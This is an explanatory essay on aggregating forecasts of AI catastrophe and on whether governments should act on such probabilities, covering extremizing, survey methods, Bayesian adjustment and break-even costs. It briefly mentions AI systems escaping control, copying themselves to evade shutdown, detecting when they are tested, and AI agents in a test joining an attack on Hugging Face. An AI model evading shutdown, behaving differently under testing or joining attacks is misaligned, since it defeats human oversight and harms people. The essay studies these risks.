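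Forecasters of AI catastrophe seem to disagree mainly because they see the world differently. They exchanged arguments for months in 2022 and 2023 without coming closer together, as they should have if they merely had different evidence. This kind of disagreement favours using the mean of their forecasts for decisions, with less weight on careless answers. The median still better describes what a typical forecaster thinks.

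Even the mean can mislead if used too early in a calculation. Two experts might put the yearly risk of extinction at 10% and 0.1%. Humanity can then expect to last 10 years if the first is right and 1,000 years if the second is, which averages to 505 years. Applying their mean risk of 5.05% every year gives about 20 years. It is safer to work out the consequences of each forecast separately and then average them.

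### Pushing the average towards 0 or 1

Some organisers make the aggregate more extreme than the average forecast, which is called extremizing. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains why with a coin that could have any bias, all equally likely. An expert who sees it land heads once should give the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads. If two experts saw the same flip, their combined forecast should still be two-thirds, but if they saw different flips and both landed heads, it should be three-quarters, because together they have seen two heads.

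The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor above 1, which moves the forecast away from 50%. A factor of 2.5 turns 70% into 89%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, in its model, a small adjustment is more likely to improve the aggregate than to harm it when forecasters have different information. Large adjustments are riskier. On Metaculus, a factor of 2.5 improved the Brier score by 0.001 but clearly worsened the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

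Applying the same factor to the five forecasts of AI catastrophe lowers 2.1% to 0.007%, a roughly three-hundredfold drop that isn't based on any new information about AI.

Extremizing could also push the average in the wrong direction. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate, not from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one, yet the usual method, which pushes away from 50%, would move both towards zero. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) likewise describes extremizing as a push away from what everyone believed beforehand. If a reader's estimate before seeing any forecasts was 0.5%, an average of 2.1% is evidence of higher risk. Moving that average 1.5 times as far from 0.5% in log-odds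 raises it to 4.3%, while moving it 1.5 times as far from 50% lowers it to 0.3%.

Shared information weakens the case for any push. In the model that Lichtendahl and colleagues use, n equally informed forecasters whose information has correlation ρ get a total weight of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

on a scale similar to log-odds, and the base rate gets 1 minus that weight. With five forecasters and a ρ of 0.6, they get 1.47 and the base rate gets −0.47. The negative weight removes the extra copies of the base rate, which every forecaster has already taken into account. If ρ is 1, the forecasters get a weight of exactly 1 and there is no push. Shared information can even make it right to pull the average back towards the base rate. Since nobody knows ρ or the base rate for AI catastrophe, it is safest not to extremize.

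### "Dissolving" AI risk

The choice of average matters even more when a forecast multiplies several uncertain steps. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic foundation, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. They estimated the chance that AGI, once invented, escapes control and causes an existential catastrophe. The survey split this into six steps adapted from a 2021 analysis by Joe Carlsmith, each assuming the ones before it. The average answers were:

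- people have strong incentives to build and use AGI (97.2%);
- aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive (72.8%);
- nobody deliberately orders the AGI to do something catastrophic (62.5%);
- the AGI gets an opportunity to do great damage (85.1%);
- it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity (57.0%);
- this amounts to an existential catastrophe (87.2%).

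Multiplied together, these give 18.7%. When the survey asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

The essay then picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six, and repeats this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the odds across the products was 1.6%, the essay's headline figure. About half of the products were below 3%, so the essay concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world. A single low answer makes the product small, and no high answer can make up for it, because probabilities can't exceed 100%.

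This result comes largely from the choice of average, though it looks like a discovery about uncertainty. Suppose there are two steps and, at each step, half the respondents say 10% and half say 90%. Multiplying the mean answers gives 25%. Picking one answer at random for each step gives four equally likely products, 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, and their mean is also 25%. Their median (9%) and the geometric mean of their odds (12.5%) are lower. The mean of the essay's 5,000 products was 9.6%. This was below 18.7% because the average answers listed above were geometric means of odds, which tend to be higher than ordinary means when most answers are above 50%.

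One critic objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%. Aida's product is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, so their mean is 47%. If their answers are mixed at random, the mean product is only 2.6%, because all but one of the 64 possible mixtures include at least one of Aida's answers, and each of those cuts the product about tenfold. Treating related steps as independent has misled forecasters before. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal recalls that in 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. A candidate strong enough to survive the early stages probably had a much better than 50% chance of surviving each later one.

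The essay's author responded by recalculating with each person's answers kept together.

| Calculation from the same survey | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI, if AGI is invented |
|---|---|
| Ask directly, then average | 23.2% |
| Average each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's answers, then take the mean | 17.3% |
| Mix people's answers, then take the mean | 9.6% |
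| Multiply each person's answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 2.3% |
| Mix people's answers, then take the geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% |

Another critic argued that people should use the arithmetic mean when betting. If a fair coin decides whether you face a 1% risk or a 49% risk, your risk before the toss is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9%. The author thought either average was defensible and that the spread of the results mattered more than any single figure.

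The critics have the better argument about decisions. Multiplying each person's own answers together and then taking the mean gives 17.3%, eleven times the headline figure, though people who volunteer for such a survey are probably more worried than most. The spread shows how much 42 people disagree, but it doesn't show that half of all possible worlds are safe. It is more useful for choosing what to study than for making decisions. Answers about whether people could contain a hostile AI accounted for much of the difference between the low and high products, so evidence on containment could change the forecast a lot.

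### Adjusting a published number

Once a reader has an aggregate, the next step is to treat it as a measurement that may be biased and noisy. Let L be the log-odds of the published forecast, and let θ be the log-odds that an unbiased assessment of all the available evidence would give. Suppose that

L = θ + b + e,

where b is a known bias and e is a random error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. Before seeing the forecast, the reader has a starting estimate of θ, m, with a standard deviation of τ. The reader first subtracts the bias, then averages the corrected forecast with the starting estimate, weighting each by one divided by its variance:

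adjusted log-odds = m + a(L − b − m), where a = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Bayes' rule gives the same result if both uncertainties follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

For example, a reader starts at 0.5% with a spread τ of 1.5, so the reader sees about a two-thirds chance that the right figure is between 0.11% and 2.2%. A panel then publishes a forecast of 5% with no known bias.

| Error of the forecast (σ) | Weight on the forecast (a) | Adjusted probability |
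|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 3.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

As the forecast's error grows, the result approaches the starting estimate of 0.5%, not zero. Showing that a forecast is worthless therefore returns the reader to the starting estimate, which may be higher than the forecast, and doesn't show that the risk is negligible. For example, someone who starts at 10%, with the same spread, and reads a forecast of 1% with an error of 3 ends up at 6.4%.

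If worried people were more likely to answer, the forecast should be corrected downward. On an extinction question, nobody can be rewarded after a yes, so the correction should be upward. If forecasters give a score after a yes only a fraction w of its normal weight, they do best to report w times the odds they believe. The bias b is then ln w, which is negative, so subtracting it raises the forecast. If w is 0.5, a published 1% becomes about 2%. A reader who is unsure how large a bias is should subtract a best guess and increase σ. If the direction is also unknown, the reader should only increase σ.

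The adjusted probability is the centre of a range in log-odds, but the number to use in a decision is the mean probability over that range. When σ is 1.5, the remaining standard deviation is 1/√(1/τ² + 1/σ²), or 1.06. The two-thirds range around the adjusted probability of 1.6% then runs from 0.56% to 4.5%. Because the range extends further above 1.6% than below it, the mean is higher, at 2.6%.

### Where the starting estimate comes from

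The formula doesn't supply the starting estimate, and there is no agreed way to choose one. Estimating the chance of a huge disaster from smaller past ones requires extreme extrapolation, even when data are plentiful. titotal describes a dataset of over 13,000 terrorist attacks. Extending its trend to the whole of humanity gives terrorism a 3-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction within fifty years, but this goes seven orders of magnitude beyond the data. For AI, there are far fewer deaths to count, and today's systems didn't cause them in the way people fear future ones might.

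A reader also can't get a starting estimate from ignorance alone. In another of titotal's examples, Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years below 5%. Geologists' estimates imply about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's 5% is about 700 times too high.

A third approach is to base the starting estimate on an analogy. No earlier technology has killed a tenth of humanity within five years, which suggests a very low estimate. But humans have driven many less capable species to extinction, which suggests a much higher one for machines more capable than people. Both comparisons are relevant, and no data can show how much weight each deserves.

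People can therefore accept the whole method and still disagree. In the next table, three readers see the same forecast of 5%, agree about its error, and are equally sure of their starting estimates (τ = 1.5).

| Starting estimate | Result if σ = 1.5 | Result if σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.23% | 0.035% |
| 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 8.7% |

The highest result is about 30 times the lowest with the smaller error and about 250 times with the larger one, so the readers end up further apart when they agree that the forecast is unreliable. They would end up closer together if they were less sure of their starting estimates. For example, if τ were 3 and σ were 1.5, the first and third readers would end up at 1.5% and 5.8%.

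A starting estimate also shouldn't already include the forecast. Someone who has read for years that experts say 5% has probably absorbed that figure, so averaging it in counts it twice. Tammet and colleagues simulated a similar mistake, in which two forecasters started from the same 30% and the combined forecast counted that 30% twice. This lost about a sixth of the forecasts' value, measured by the logarithmic score.

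### Ranges and shared sources

A single number hides most of this uncertainty. In one survey that titotal describes, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. An organiser can show the disagreement by publishing the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the answers, along with the number of respondents.

However, forecasters who share a mistake can agree closely, so the range of their opinions doesn't measure how far they could be from the truth. The two-thirds range from the adjustment allows for shared mistakes only if the reader has included them in σ.

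Forecasts that rely on the same sources should count as one forecast. Suppose four AI models that read the same web pages each give 6%, a panel of experts gives 2%, and a group of superforecasters gives 0.4% (invented figures). The geometric mean of all six forecasts is 3.2%. Counting the four models as one forecast lowers it to 1.7%. The correction is rough, because the models may not be exact copies and the experts may have read the same pages too.

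It helps to record which sources each forecast uses, not just how much each pair overlaps. Tammet and colleagues consider three arguments for a conclusion, where the second shares one premise with the first and another with the third. The chance that at least one argument holds is 89.8%, but combining the arguments two at a time, even with the right overlap for each pair, gives 83.2%.

When questions resolve, an organiser can use the results to decide how much weight to give each forecaster. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* did this for AI models, with more than 1,000 shared questions in each comparison. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked against outcomes, so their weights have to come from judgment.

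### One forecast from start to finish

Suppose twelve people answer the question from the beginning: if an AI system matches the best human researchers by the end of 2028, will AI kill all humans by 2040? All the figures here are invented. Eight people worked separately and give probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 20%. The other four are on a team that relied on a single report, and each gives 10%.

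The adjustment uses log-odds, so the first step is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 1.9% for all twelve answers. Counting the team once leaves nine answers and lowers the mean to 1.1%. Correcting for the missing payout then raises the forecast to 2.1% if w is 0.5.

The reader then estimates the error by adding variances in log-odds. The nine answers have a variance of 4.44, so the sampling variance of their average is 4.44/9, or 0.49. Errors that all nine share don't show up in the spread of the answers, but they add 1.90 if the correlation between errors is 0.3. Another 0.48 allows for the possibility that w was 0.25 or 1, and 1.1 covers selection and wording, whose direction is unclear. The total is about 4, so σ is about 2.

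The starting estimate has to answer the same question as the forecast, under the same condition. If the starting estimate is 0.5% with a spread of 1.5, the forecast gets a weight of 0.36 and the adjusted probability is 0.85%. About two-thirds of the adjusted distribution lies between 0.26% and 2.8%, and its mean is 1.6%.

The 1.6% forecast still applies only if the condition comes true. If the reader gives the condition a 20% chance and puts the risk at 0.2% if it doesn't come true, the overall probability is 0.2 × 1.6% + 0.8 × 0.2%, or about 0.5%.

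The small number of forecasters matters little. Adding a thousand similar forecasters with the same average would remove nearly all of the sampling error but raise the 0.85% only to 0.89%. Leaving out the correction for the missing payout would lower the 0.85% to 0.66%. The starting estimate matters much more. A reader who starts at 5% ends up at 3.7%, and one who starts at 0.01% ends up at 0.07%.

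## Whether governments should act on the numbers

An official who receives a forecast of AI catastrophe, even one adjusted for its known faults, must decide whether to base policy on it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that officials should not, because a state owes people a justification for the burdens it imposes on them. They accept that people can put probabilities on one-off events, and they don't mind companies using such forecasts.

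### The argument and its replies

Most risk estimates rest on past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accidents from the records of similar drivers, and choosing different records might change the estimate by 20%. People have suggested comparing extinction through AI with extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

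A product manager at Metaculus, writing in a personal capacity, replied that forecasters can do useful work with few past cases. Metaculus forecasters gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion, while some news outlets were still predicting that Russia wouldn't invade. That is a good record on a hard question, but the forecasters had many earlier invasions to draw on. A reader of the essay proposed a closer comparison for AI, the meetings between peoples with very unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs, but even that can't show whether the risk is nearer 0.1% or 10%.

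A tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should happen. They can also estimate how big an impact must be to darken the skies and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technical progress and politics. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing an engineering method that traces the pathways by which a system could cause harm. It criticizes current methods for relying on selective testing and undocumented assumptions. The proposed method would let outsiders inspect each assumption, but somebody would still have to guess many of the probabilities.

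Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have only their judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show who is right, because it hardly reveals errors about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports less than 1%. They calculate that identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

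Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in which questions each one gets hides the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. About 1,000 of these would concern events less likely than 1%. Nobody has close to 1,000 resolved questions about AI events that unlikely, so the premise still holds with these smaller numbers.

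Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. Besides the effect of who chooses to work on AI, they point out that a high estimate can signal commitment in AI safety circles. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants restrictions. But anyone who wants to know whether the estimates are too high or too low has to consider both sets of reasons, including that forecasters can't collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction, which pushes forecasts down.

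The last premise is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Such a ban would definitely burden many people and companies in order to prevent a speculative harm.

Several readers replied that governments already act on this kind of judgment. One wrote that if much of the national security community put a 5% chance on Russia using nuclear weapons next year, nobody would tell ministers to ignore it as unscientific. Another pointed out that if a spaceship landed, people would expect the government to keep the aliens away from the public before anyone had data on them. A government that lets a company build a dangerous system is also relying on an estimate, in this case a low one, and the people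 exposed to the risk can reasonably reject that estimate too. Allowing products by default makes sense for most of them, but it is harder to defend when a mistake could kill people who never agreed to take part.

The conclusion of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay goes further than its premises. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible. As a reader objected, the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that a restriction would raise it. The premises do support the narrower conclusion that a published probability can't justify a burdensome rule on its own.

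### Whether words would be better

"Negligible" is also an estimate, but it is vaguer than a percentage. The Metaculus employee cited an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned probabilities to various phrases, and their answers varied widely. Another reader noted that "extremely unlikely" could mean 2% or 0.0001%. People prepare for a 2% chance of a house fire but ignore a 0.0001% chance.

Numbers also let readers find inconsistencies that phrases like "very unlikely" and "somewhat more worried" would hide, as an example in the Metaculus employee's reply unintentionally shows. A sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. A 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000 to the total, which is ten times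 the sceptic's original estimate. To be consistent, the sceptic could raise the estimate to no more than one in 10,000 after the attack.

People misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her estimate was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for the label. Gold would prefer AI company staff to warn people by explaining how things could go wrong, without giving a probability. Such explanations are essential, but an official can't work out from them alone whether a danger deserves ten million dollars or ten billion.

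Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that even an accurate number would help much. People make forecasts for many reasons besides informing decisions, such as making conversation, getting attention and building a reputation. Even a sincere forecast can be about the wrong thing. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They may have got the total right, but they hadn't considered whether people would want that power in mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Harford thinks they would have done better to hire a science-fiction writer.

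A 2% risk of AI catastrophe that comes mostly from engineered viruses calls for different laws from one that comes mostly from systems nobody can shut down. That is a good reason to ask forecasters for a separate probability for each cause, and to write scenarios. But scenarios without probabilities give a government no way to choose which to prepare for.

### When the number changes the decision

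Whether an official needs an accurate probability depends on the policy. Let p be the probability of an AI catastrophe without the policy, L the loss it would cause, f the share of the risk that the policy removes, and C what the policy costs. The policy prevents an expected loss of p × f × L, so it pays for itself if

p > C / (fL).

Suppose L is $330 trillion, or about $400,000 for each of the 820 million people in a tenth of humanity. A $10 billion measure that cuts the risk by a tenth then breaks even at a probability of 0.03%, and a $5 trillion measure that halves the risk breaks even at 3%.

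| Forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | Probability | Expected saving from the $10 billion measure | Expected saving from the $5 trillion measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.73% | $240 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 2% | $660 billion | $3.3 trillion |
| AI experts, 2022 | 5% | $1.7 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 6% | $2.0 trillion | $9.9 trillion |

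All four forecasts are high enough to justify the $10 billion measure, and even the lowest is 24 times as high as it needs to be. A sceptic who starts at 0.01% and gives very little weight to a forecast of 5% would end up at about 0.035%, which is just enough to justify the measure. Officials can therefore decide on it without knowing who is right. They can't do that for the $5 trillion measure, because only two of the four forecasts justify it and no available method can reliably tell a 2% risk from a 5% one.

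The formula also makes precise the claim that refusing to give a number still implies one. A government that accepts these figures for cost, effect and loss but rejects the $10 billion measure is acting as if the risk were below 0.03%. But the decision alone reveals only the government's view of p, f and L multiplied together, so it may think the risk is high and the measure useless.

### Testing the assumptions

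The value placed on a life matters as much as the forecast. At $4 million per person instead of $400,000, both break-even points fall to a tenth, and all four forecasts support even the $5 trillion measure. If the loss also includes everyone who would have been born after an extinction, the loss can be made so large that any probability above zero justifies any expense. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Such a rule gives no guidance, because it justifies every measure that might help.

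Small reductions in risk can look valuable without such an extreme assumption. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million expected lives. That is right if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, but removing 0.1% of a 2% risk would save only about 160,000. Gowers was unsure how worried to be but still agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. The argument doesn't need a precise estimate of the risk, but it does need an estimate of how much mathematicians can reduce it, and there is even less evidence about that.

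A policy might also increase the risk, for example by driving research to less careful countries. Suppose the $5 trillion measure has an 80% chance of halving the risk and a 20% chance of raising it by half. On average it removes 30% of the risk (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5), so the break-even probability rises from 3% to 5%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the measure removes nothing on average, and no forecast can justify it. If harm is more likely than benefit, a higher forecast makes the measure look worse. So if restrictions would increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, that would be a much stronger argument against them than the unreliability of p, but the claim needs its own evidence.

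The formula requires the probability of catastrophe without the policy, but published forecasts of AI catastrophe usually include guesses about what governments will do. A reader of the essay gave the example of asteroids. If everybody expects governments to deflect any large asteroid, the forecast chance of an impact will be close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the deflection programme. Similarly, a forecaster might put the risk of AI catastrophe at 4% without the $5 trillion measure and 2% with it, and see a 70% chance that governments adopt it. The forecaster's overall probability would then be 2.6%. An official who compared that with the 3% break-even point would reject the measure, even though the relevant figure is 4%.

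The forecast also has to cover the period in which the measure works. If the $10 billion measure stopped working after 2030, the relevant forecasts would be those for 2030, which range from 0.01% to 0.47%, and the lowest would no longer support the measure.

### Deciding without a single estimate

Since nobody can establish the right probability, a government could look for a policy that does reasonably well across the whole range. One method is to work out, for each probability in that range, how much worse each option is than the best one. The next table shows these differences for the two measures above, in trillions of dollars.

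| Option | Risk is 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.02 | 0.65 | 3.25 | 11.50 |
| $10 billion measure | 0 | 0 | 1.61 | 8.21 |
| $5 trillion measure | 4.86 | 2.35 | 0 | 0 |

If the range stops at 5%, the $10 billion measure has the smallest worst-case shortfall, at $1.61 trillion. If it extends to 10%, the $5 trillion measure has the smallest, at $4.86 trillion. The choice changes once the range includes risks above about 7.5%. With this method, a government doesn't have to pick one probability, but somebody still has to decide which probabilities are too extreme to include.

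Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and these are easier to agree on. Protecting power grids against cyberattacks, for instance, is useful whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. But such policies can still do far too little if the risk is 10%.

Precaution means acting against a grave and irreversible harm without waiting for proof. On AI, it can support opposite policies, because people can imagine a catastrophe from building powerful AI and also one from not having it, such as a pandemic it would have stopped. To choose between these policies, a government still has to judge which catastrophe is more probable.

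Governments can also pay for research before they decide. Suppose officials think the risk is equally likely to be 0.5% or 5.5%. The average is 3%, so the $5 trillion measure roughly breaks even. If they could learn which figure is right, they would buy the measure only at 5.5%, for a net gain of about $4 trillion. There is a one-in-two chance of that, so the research is worth up to $2 trillion, and even a 1% chance of settling the question is worth about $20 billion. The same research is worth nothing for the $10 billion measure, because both figures are far above its break-even point of 0.03% and officials would buy it either way. But such information is hard to get. In the 2023 study of sceptics and worried forecasters, the best sign that anyone found was expected to close only about 5% of their disagreement. Research on whether a safeguard works may be a better use of money, because experiments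 can answer that question.

A trigger commits a government to act if a particular event happens. Officials might put the risk at 2%, too low to justify the $5 trillion measure, but see a 20% chance that testers will find an AI able to copy itself and evade shutdown. Such a finding would raise their estimate to 7%, and otherwise they would lower it to 0.75%. They should reject the measure today but could commit now to adopting it after such a finding, which has an expected gain of $1.3 trillion. But if the delay means the measure removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, the break-even point rises to 7.6%, and the measure is no longer worth its cost even at a 7% risk. Tests can also miss such an AI, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

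### What official bodies do

Official bodies mostly avoid putting a probability on AI catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with guidance from over 100 experts, describes loss of control as a risk of "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". It does use forecasts of what AI will be able to do, developed with the Forecasting Research Institute. That is close to the role Narayanan and Kapoor would give forecasting, since people can check predictions about AI's abilities. Such checks have shown that forecasters repeatedly underestimated progress.

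Bengio's team calls the government's problem an "evidence dilemma". Acting early can entrench rules that don't work, and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Publishing a report every year doesn't remove the dilemma. The team's 2026 report, which covers evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. The following July, hundreds of AI agents in an OpenAI test joined the attack on Hugging Face. The incident didn't meet the report's definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear way to regain it, but it shows how quickly such an assessment can become outdated.

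*The International AI Safety Report* also explains why laws can't easily set a limit. It is still hard to say how likely a model must be to undermine human control before mandatory measures are justified, and several abilities may be more dangerous together than separately. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these practices into law. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats a summary, from the report's first edition, of expert opinion on loss of control within several years. Some experts find it implausible, some find it likely, and others think it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

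The UK government assigns likelihoods to other dangers in its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), which assesses the most serious risks to the country by likelihood and impact. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026) reports that the register's most severe risks are a pandemic and a failure of the water supply, both rated highly likely and potentially catastrophic. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks this year, including several cyber threats, and that AI is making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

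The UK government treats the broader dangers of AI separately. Its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, from July 2025, lists AI among 26 long-term problems and says that the usual probabilistic assessments are "less effective" for these. Officials used workshops and scenarios instead. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the next national register would include loss of control. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the science department's own AI risk register already covers such scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes further scenarios for 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off, which departments can use to test their plans.

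A briefing by the House of Lords Library for a debate in January 2026 likewise calls the likelihood of loss of control over AI uncertain. It quotes Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, who said it would be "reckless to ignore the potential for it to cause harm". At the time, the UK had no law specific to AI, though the government had said it intended to introduce one.

This practice follows much of what Harford, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it spares ministers from defending a number that nobody can check. But while readers can compare a pandemic with a water failure, they can't compare either with loss of control, which makes it hard to judge whether the government spends too much or too little on AI.

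### The study that called the risk intolerable

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study of 272 experts, comes closest to comparing AI risks with an official limit. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The experts completed three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" and cost-effective efforts.

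| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm with no new safeguards | With pragmatic efforts | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 43% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

Five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% even with these efforts, and all 24 stayed above 5%. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks and would probably require action. They don't give the frameworks' numerical limits. If a limit were, hypothetically, one in 10,000 a year, a 10% chance over five years would be about 200 times the limit.

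But the comparison is fair only if the limit and the forecast cover the same harm, and this study's definition of catastrophe includes a $100 billion loss. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because AI-related damage in some categories already exceeded that. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion. Cutting that risk by a tenth would save only $1 billion, so the $10 billion measure would not be worth its cost. The same measure would easily be worth its cost against a 0.73% chance that a tenth of humanity dies, so a 10% risk can be much less urgent than a risk below 1%.

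Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose specialists in AI risk, who had no proven record as forecasters. Some experts nominated themselves, and all rated only the risks in their own field, which may especially worry them. The team calls 10% a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warns that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across it.

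The study is still useful to officials because it states what the experts should assume about policy, which most forecasts don't, and estimates how much of the risk new efforts would remove. But the team deliberately kept its description of those efforts brief, so the experts may have imagined very different ones. The team also didn't ask what any measure would cost, so officials can't work out a break-even point from the results.

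### What a published forecast should state

Narayanan and Kapoor think every forecast should come with a clear explanation of how people made it and what evidence they considered. They praise the 2022 tournament for this, and would have policymakers ignore surveys that publish only a combined number. That is too harsh on surveys that describe their methods and respondents as fully as Grace's does, but an official can't weigh a bare number. A useful report would include:

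- the event, its threshold, the deadline and the date of the forecast;
- any condition, and what the forecasters assumed about new laws and safeguards;
- how many people the organiser invited, how many answered and how they were chosen;
- what the organiser paid or scored them for;
- the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the answers, and how the organiser combined them;
- the main evidence, and any sources that many of the forecasters shared;
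- a separate probability for each main cause;
- events in the next few years that would raise or lower the forecast.

Harford reports the AI models' forecast of a catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, while the Forecasting Research Institute's figure at launch was 6%. The dashboard changes every week, so they may both be right, but nobody can tell without a date for each figure.

An adjusted figure should also appear with its starting estimate, because the starting estimate can affect which policy a government chooses. In the earlier example, twelve invented forecasters estimated the chance that AI kills all humans by 2040 if an AI system matches the best human researchers by the end of 2028. Using the same answers, a reader who started from 0.01% would end at 0.07%, one who started from 0.5% at 0.85%, and one who started from 5% at 3.7%.

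Extinction would kill ten times as many people as the catastrophe in the break-even example, so at the same value per life, the $5 trillion measure would pay for itself at a probability of 0.3%. If the condition came true, an official who started from 0.5% or 5% should support the measure, and one who started from 0.01% should not.
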